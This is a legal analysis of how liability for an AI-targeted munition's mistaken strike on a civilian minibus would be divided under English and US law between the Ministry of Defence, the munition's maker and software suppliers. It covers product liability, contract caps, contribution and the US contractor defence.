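Unlike the widow, the corporal can claim from the Armed Forces Compensation Scheme, which pays soldiers for injuries caused by their service, whether or not anyone was at fault. It pays lump sums of up to £650,000, plus a continuing income for the most seriously hurt. He normally has seven years to apply. He can also sue, but he cannot recover twice for the same loss.

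## How liability is shared with manufacturers and software suppliers

The widow and the corporal could sue the British company that made the munition, or the US firm that trained its recognition model, instead of the Ministry. No English court appears to have extended combat immunity to a manufacturer, so a firm accused of carelessness in its own offices would probably have to defend itself on the facts. If the Ministry has already paid the victims, it can try to recover part of the money from the firms, but its chances depend largely on the terms of the contracts.

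### Carelessness by the makers

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case about an alleged snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who eventually use its product, even if they bought nothing from it. Later courts extended the duty to bystanders, including a pedestrian hit by part of a badly repaired lorry wheel. No English court appears to have applied it to a weapon that hit the wrong people in a war. The firms would argue that the duty should not extend to such cases, even though civilians on the road are obvious potential victims of a weapon that attacks vehicles.

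A claim in negligence does not depend on whether software is a "product", so it covers the US firm's model as well as the munition. The widow would have to prove that the firm fell below the standard of a reasonably competent developer. JSP 936 would help her, although it binds Ministry of Defence staff and not the firm. In it, the Ministry warned in 2024 that further training can damage a model's existing abilities, so the firm could hardly claim two years later that nobody in the field knew of the danger.

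A claimant would not have to name the engineer responsible for a defect. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that the victims of a crash caused by a badly made Dunlop tyre did not have to identify the worker who had made the mistake.

The firm's best defence would be that it expected the Army to test the update. The ruling in *Donoghue* rested on the assumption that nobody would examine the bottle between the factory and the customer, whereas the Ministry's own policy requires it to retest a changed model. The defence would be reasonable if the firm had sent the update with a note listing what it had and had not tested, but poor if it had installed the update overnight through an automatic channel, because nobody would have had a realistic chance to test it.

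A supplier's duty can also continue after delivery. In 2011 an ejector seat made by Martin-Baker threw a Red Arrows pilot, Sean Cunningham, out of a parked aircraft, and his parachute failed to open because a bolt was too tight. The company had not warned the RAF in writing about the danger of over-tightening the bolt. It later admitted a health and safety offence and was fined £1.1 million in 2018. If the munition's maker learned from another customer that the new model was misidentifying minibuses, it would have to tell the Army quickly.

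Programmers are personally liable for their negligence, but their employers are also liable for what they do at work. Victims nearly always sue the employer, because it has the money and the insurance. The employer can in theory recover the damages from the employee, as the House of Lords confirmed in 1957 in a case about a lorry driver, but employers seldom try. Freelance programmers are more exposed, because a firm is not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors. A volunteer who wrote a piece of open-source software years earlier, with no idea that anyone would put it in a weapon, would probably not be liable.

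### Whether software is a product

Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that anyone was careless. They can sue the manufacturer, a company that put its own brand on the product, or the company that imported it into the UK to sell. The Act protects anyone the product injures, not only people who bought it.

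Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. Goods include "any ship, aircraft or vehicle", and the Act has no exception for weapons, so a munition is a product.

Liability for the model is harder to determine. If the munition's maker installed the model before delivery, it was part of the munition, and the maker is liable for a dangerous component even if another firm supplied it. An update sent over a data link may not count as goods. In a 1996 dispute over a council's faulty tax software, a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program is goods but the program alone is not, though his remark does not bind later courts. The definition "excludes many modern systems", according to Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of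 Product Liability Law* (2026).

The update's timing creates a second difficulty, because a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and the munitions left the factory with the old model. The maker would therefore be strictly liable if the faulty model had been on board at delivery, but perhaps not if it arrived nine days before the strike. That distinction makes little sense, since the same firm trained both versions and the deaths would be the same in either case.

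### What makes a weapon defective

A product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally" are entitled to expect. Because a munition is meant to kill people, the question is whether it does so in the way its users have reason to expect. A court would consider the warnings and instructions that came with it, and what the maker could expect the buyer to do. If the maker had clearly disclosed a 2% false-alarm rate and explained how it was measured, a munition that performed at that rate might not be defective, but one that performed at 6% would be much harder to defend.

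A producer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for makers of such goods to discover the defect. Software firms might hope to use this defence because nobody can fully explain what a trained model has learned. But the High Court rejected it in a 2001 case about people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, holding that it does not cover a known risk. The blood authorities knew that some donations were infected, although for part of the period they had no test to identify them. The danger of retraining is also known, and in the minibus case a test would have detected it.

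The Act also excuses a defect that results from complying with a requirement imposed by or under legislation. A specification in a Ministry contract is not legislation, so following one would not qualify. The US firm has a narrower defence as the maker of a component. It is not liable if the fault lay wholly in the munition's design or in instructions from the munition's maker. That could apply if the maker had ordered the firm to lower the threshold for attacking so that the munitions would miss fewer tanks.

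### Weapons used abroad

When someone sues a company over an injury abroad, English judges choose the governing law under EU rules that Britain kept after Brexit, not under the 1995 Act that applies to claims against the Ministry. The corporal and the British maker are both based in England, so English law would normally govern his claim. The law governing the widow's claim depends partly on where the maker sold the product. If her country's army had bought the same munition, her country's law would probably apply. If the maker had sold it only in Britain, English law could apply.

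Even if English law governs the claim, the 1987 Act may not cover a death on a foreign road. In a 2014 case about hip implants that DePuy had made in England, the High Court held that the Act did not protect people injured outside Europe by products marketed and supplied there. The minibus case differs because the maker supplied the munition to a British buyer in Britain. The corporal therefore has a good argument that the Act applies, and the widow has a weaker one. No court appears to have decided the point for a weapon, so a careful lawyer would plead negligence as well.

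Claims under the Act also expire ten years after the producer supplied the product. If the maker delivered the munitions in June 2025, nobody could claim under the Act after June 2035, even if the Ministry did not admit the strike until 2036.

### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027, and expects to publish a final report late in 2027. The Government will then decide whether to change the law, so the present Act would almost certainly apply if the munition hit the minibus on 1 March 2027.

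The provisional proposals would fix many of the problems with the widow's claim. Software and AI systems would count as products, and downloads as supply. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) adds that software developers would become liable, as would anyone who substantially modifies a product. The ten-year limit would restart if a producer substantially modified a product, so the update could give her a new claim against the firm that trained it. The proposals might also affect the Army if its own engineers retrained the model on pictures from Ukraine, because the engineers would then have modified it.

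The commissioners also suggest a way to deal with missing evidence, which would matter for a weapon that destroys itself. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) explains that in exceptionally difficult cases a defendant could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. On a claim worth £300,000, the maker could accept the defect, with damages starting at £150,000, or try to prove that the destroyed munition had been working properly. The commissioners would keep the existing defences, including the one for defects that nobody could have discovered.

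Great Britain is behind the EU on product liability law. EU member states had to put a new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive also covers Northern Ireland, so a munition sold in Belfast could come under stricter rules than the same munition sold in Bristol. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the Government promised in the budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. That could eventually matter if an enemy took over a munition through a security hole the maker had left open.

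### What the Ministry's contracts can require

The Ministry builds its contracts partly from numbered standard conditions called DEFCONs, which project teams select to suit each purchase. Many cover paperwork. DEFCON 627 requires a certificate that the goods conform to the contract, and DEFCON 609 deals with the contractor's records. A few deal with who bears a loss. DEFCON 684 limits the Ministry's claims over aviation products, so a maker would have a reason to want its loitering munition classed as an aviation product.

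For this kind of accident, the terms that the parties negotiate for the particular contract are likely to matter more.

- A warranty is a promise about the product, and a supplier that breaks it owes damages even if it was not careless.
- A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other.
- Under an indemnity, one party promises to cover losses that the other suffers, often including claims by outsiders.

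A warranty that the munition "accurately identifies armoured vehicles" would lead to arguments over what "accurately" means. A useful warranty would promise a false-alarm rate of no more than 2% on an agreed set of pictures after every update. On 500 pictures of civilian vehicles, a model with a 2% rate should make about 10 mistakes, and a model with a 6% rate about 30. The Ministry could distinguish the two models in an afternoon, and the supplier could not easily dispute the result.

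If the contract makes no promises about quality, the law implies some. Goods sold by a business must normally be of satisfactory quality and fit for any purpose the buyer has made known, whereas services normally require only reasonable care and skill. A supplier would therefore prefer to describe its software updates as a service, while the Ministry would prefer to buy them as goods.

A liability cap in a supply contract can't reduce what victims receive. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the person injured, and victims and their families are not parties to the supply contract. The cap only decides how the Ministry of Defence and the supplier divide the cost, so English courts will usually enforce it between two experienced parties. It will not protect a supplier from liability for its own fraud, such as inventing test results.

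Most of the duties in JSP 936's short section on suppliers fall on the Ministry's own staff. Teams must make AI suppliers demonstrate that they are competent to deliver products to a level of confidence that matches how the products will be used. If a supplier builds on other people's software, as most do, the team must require "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The section also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from. A supplier that delivered a poorly documented model would have broken a duty only if the team had put these requirements into the contract.

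The Ministry of Defence also leaves developers to get their own legal advice on the laws that apply to developing their product. This is normal, but a small software firm might conclude that the law of armed conflict is the customer's responsibility. The Ministry notes that many AI suppliers are new to defence, so its contracts should state what the model will be used for and which mistakes could kill people.

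### Who controls the updates, the data and the logs

A court is likely to put more of the blame on a supplier that keeps more control over a weapon after selling it, for example by being able to change the weapon's AI model whenever it likes. If the contract says that only the Ministry of Defence can release an update to troops, most of the blame for releasing an untested one moves to the Ministry.

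| What someone controls | If the supplier controls it | If the Ministry controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing updates | The supplier may have to answer for sending an untested model | The Ministry may have to answer for accepting one |
| Training data | The supplier must explain why local minibuses were missing | The Ministry must explain why it provided no pictures of them |
| Logs and old model versions | The Ministry may be unable to prove the supplier's share | The Ministry can compare the versions itself |
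| The threshold for attacking | The supplier may have to answer for an unsafe setting | The battlegroup has to answer for its choice |

JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, considering access to data, algorithms and models, and clear ownership of intellectual property, when setting contract conditions. Under one standard condition, DEFCON 703, the Ministry owns intellectual property created under the contract. Under another, DEFCON 91, the supplier generally keeps ownership of the software and the Ministry gets rights to use it. The right to use a model does not necessarily include access to the images used to train it.

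American export controls can also be an obstacle, because the US firm may need its government's permission to send technical data to British engineers, and a British court cannot grant that permission. The Ministry of Defence tells staff to check whether export rules would stop them from maintaining or modifying the AI. They should check before signing, while the Ministry can still choose another supplier.

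A claimant's lawyers can themselves seek documents held in America, under a federal statute that lets US courts order people and companies in the United States to produce evidence for use in foreign proceedings. A judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the firm holding the documents would probably object that they are secret. The Ministry could make the same request, but it would be embarrassing to need a US court's help to find out how its own weapon works.

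### Dividing £2.4 million

When two parties are liable for the same harm, the victims can collect full compensation from either one. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the party that paid recover a share from the other. The judge sets that share at what is "just and equitable", taking into account how far each party was responsible for the damage.

Suppose the damages and costs for the minibus come to £2.4 million, and the maker and the US firm count as a single supplier for now. If the judge puts 40% of the responsibility on the supplier, its share is £0.96 million and the Ministry's is £1.44 million. But if the contract caps what the Ministry can recover from the supplier at £0.5 million, the Ministry pays £1.9 million, or 79%.

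| Supplier's share of responsibility | Ministry bears, with no cap | Ministry bears, with a £0.5m cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £1.92m | £1.92m |
| 40% | £1.44m | £1.90m |
| 80% | £0.48m | £1.90m |

Once the supplier's share of liability reaches about 21%, the cap limits its payment to £0.5 million, however much more it was to blame. The cap therefore removes the supplier's financial reason to avoid worse mistakes.

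How much the Ministry can recover also depends on the wording of the cap. The 1978 Act gives effect to an enforceable contract term that regulates or excludes contribution, but a term covering only claims "for breach of this contract" may not limit the statutory claim. The Ministry would then argue that it can recover the full £0.96 million. A cap on every kind of claim might be used up by the Ministry's own losses, leaving nothing for contribution. If 500 munitions at £20,000 each were unusable, the stock alone would be worth £10 million.

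The result may also depend on whom the families sue. If they collect the whole £2.4 million from the supplier, it can claim £1.44 million from the Ministry and pay the remaining £0.96 million itself, because the cap limits the Ministry's claims but not the families'. The supplier could avoid this by obtaining an indemnity from the Ministry for anything above the cap, which would let it recover £1.9 million and pay only £0.5 million. Without the indemnity, the families' choice of whom to sue shifts £0.46 million between the Treasury and the supplier.

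A party has to contribute to the damages only if it is liable to the victim. Suppose the judge finds that the supplier was negligent and that the only careless person on the Army's side was the major, whom combat immunity protects. The Ministry is not liable, so the supplier pays the whole £2.4 million even if the major was mostly at fault. The Crown's defences therefore shift costs to suppliers as well as victims. A supplier that understands this will ask for an indemnity, and the Ministry may then pay under the contract what it avoided paying in court.

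The British maker can also owe more than it can recover from its supplier. Suppose its contract with the US firm caps that firm's liability at a year's licence fees, say £80,000. If the model caused all the harm, the maker could owe the Ministry £0.5 million and recover less than a sixth of it. The Ministry has no contract with the US firm, so it could claim a contribution directly and without a cap, provided that the firm was liable to the families and an English court accepted jurisdiction. An English court can often bring in a foreign company as a "necessary or proper party" to a case already under way against a British one.

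The Ministry can still seek a contribution from the supplier after a genuine settlement with the families. It does not have to prove that it was liable, provided that the facts the families alleged would have made it so. It must start its claim within two years of the settlement, or it could lose the £0.96 million.

### Proving fault among 26 suppliers

The figures so far are based on a single supplier, but 26 companies have ASGARD contracts. Computer Weekly names ten of them, including Anduril, Helsing, BT, Oracle and Deloitte.

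Suppose the label "armoured vehicle" was wrong, and the error is equally likely to have come from the firm that prepared the data, the one that trained the model, the one that wrote the application or the one that installed the software. There is a 25% chance that each firm caused it, and a claimant normally needs more than 50%, so the claims against all four fail even though one of them must be responsible. English courts have relaxed this rule for workers who developed a cancer caused by asbestos after several employers exposed them to it, but have been reluctant to extend the exception much further.

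The strict liability rules may not help either, because they work best when one company made the finished product, and no company did if the Ministry combined the parts itself. The Ministry could also defend a strict liability claim by saying it never supplied the system to anyone. The families would do better to sue the Ministry in negligence over how it combined and tested the parts, if its other defences allow that.

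The Ministry would then have to work out which firm to pursue. This would be much easier if it required every firm to record what it received and passed on. If the data firm supplied a correctly labelled picture of a minibus and the model firm's software returned "armoured vehicle", the error began with the model. JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread between connected systems, which gives them a good reason to insist on such records.

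With good records, dividing liability is simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge assigns the Ministry 40% of £2.4 million, the application firm 30%, the model firm 20% and the data firm 10%. They would pay £0.96 million, £0.72 million, £0.48 million and £0.24 million. If the model firm is bankrupt, the judge could spread its £0.48 million over the others in proportion to their shares. The Ministry would then pay £1.2 million, the application firm £0.9 million and the data firm £0.3 million. Small suppliers therefore have reason to care whether the other firms in the network are insured.

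### The American defence for contractors

American law gives suppliers more protection. In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected from such a claim if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of. The defence does not normally apply to standard commercial products or to features that the specifications did not cover.

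In *Koohi v United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air-defence system. They alleged that Aegis had design defects, according to the judgment on Justia. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both the government and the companies. Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat in wartime, and the judges thought that imposing a duty of care on the manufacturers would undermine it. They did not decide whether Aegis was defective. Three years earlier, in *Nejad v United States*, Judge Tashima had dismissed a claim by the families of four other passengers against the United States and 12 contractors.

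The protection is now narrower. In the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier sued a company that ran services at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, where one of its workers, a Taliban operative, had built a bomb and blown himself up. The Army found that the company had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The justices let the claim proceed by six votes to three, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the victim complains of. The majority opinion does not mention *Koohi*, but its reasoning makes that ruling harder to rely on when the manufacturer made the design choice itself.

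If the US Army had fired the munition, the untested update would look more like the Bagram case than the helicopter hatch, because the government did not ask for the fault that made the model confuse minibuses with tanks. The firm might have a defence if the Army had specified the training pictures and the attack threshold, and had been warned about the missing tests. If the buyer is the British Ministry of Defence, the US firm may not have this defence, because it exists to protect decisions of the United States.

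The widow could try to sue the US firm in America, where juries sometimes award much larger sums. The firm would ask the judge to dismiss the case so that it could be heard in England. In *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a case about a plane crash in Scotland that had killed Scottish passengers, although the aircraft and its propeller were made in America. Judges often dismiss such cases only if the company accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction, which would solve one of the widow's problems in England.

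English law has no general equivalent of the American rule in *Boyle*. A manufacturer that followed the Ministry's design can argue that it was not careless to do so, unless the danger was obvious, but this defence depends on the facts and does not block the claim. The difference matters less because British soldiers can sue the Ministry, whereas American soldiers generally cannot sue their own government over injuries in service, which leaves the contractor as the obvious target. If an English court adopted the American rule, it would protect manufacturers in cases where combat immunity may already protect the Ministry.

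### Whether suppliers should pay more

The case for making suppliers pay more is strongest for mistakes that only they can prevent cheaply. The US firm could have run the new model on its old test pictures before sending it out, at almost no cost, whereas a major in the field had no way to do so. If the firm knows that it will pay nothing, or never more than £0.5 million, its engineers have little reason other than conscience to put testing ahead of deadlines.

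Firms reply that they would pass the cost on in their prices or stop selling to the Army. *Boyle* rested partly on that argument, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that American contractors would reconsider their prices after the Bagram judgment. If a supplier expected to pay its £0.96 million share once for every 5,000 munitions sold, it would need to add £192 to the price of each, which is just under 1% for a munition costing £20,000. If the Ministry refused to pay that increase, it would save money by leaving the risk with people on foreign roads or with its own compensation budget.

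The stronger objection concerns rare disasters. One bad update can reach every munition on the same day, so the claims would come all at once instead of one for every 5,000 sold. A software firm with 40 employees could not survive the claims from 30 faulty strikes, and an insurer might refuse to cover them. Unlimited liability would therefore favour large firms, although some of the most capable are small and new to defence. The UK faced a similar problem during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it agreed to indemnify vaccine manufacturers because it wanted new products quickly and the companies did not want to carry the whole risk.

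The Ministry can absorb a rare loss of £50 million much more easily than a small firm, so a cap on liability is reasonable for faults that a supplier looked for and missed in good faith. A cap is much harder to justify when a supplier releases an update without the agreed tests or keeps quiet about bad results. A contract could leave liability for those two failures uncapped, since a supplier can avoid both even if it can't predict what its model will do. If a firm still refused to sell on those terms, the Army would have reason to doubt the firm's updates before using them.
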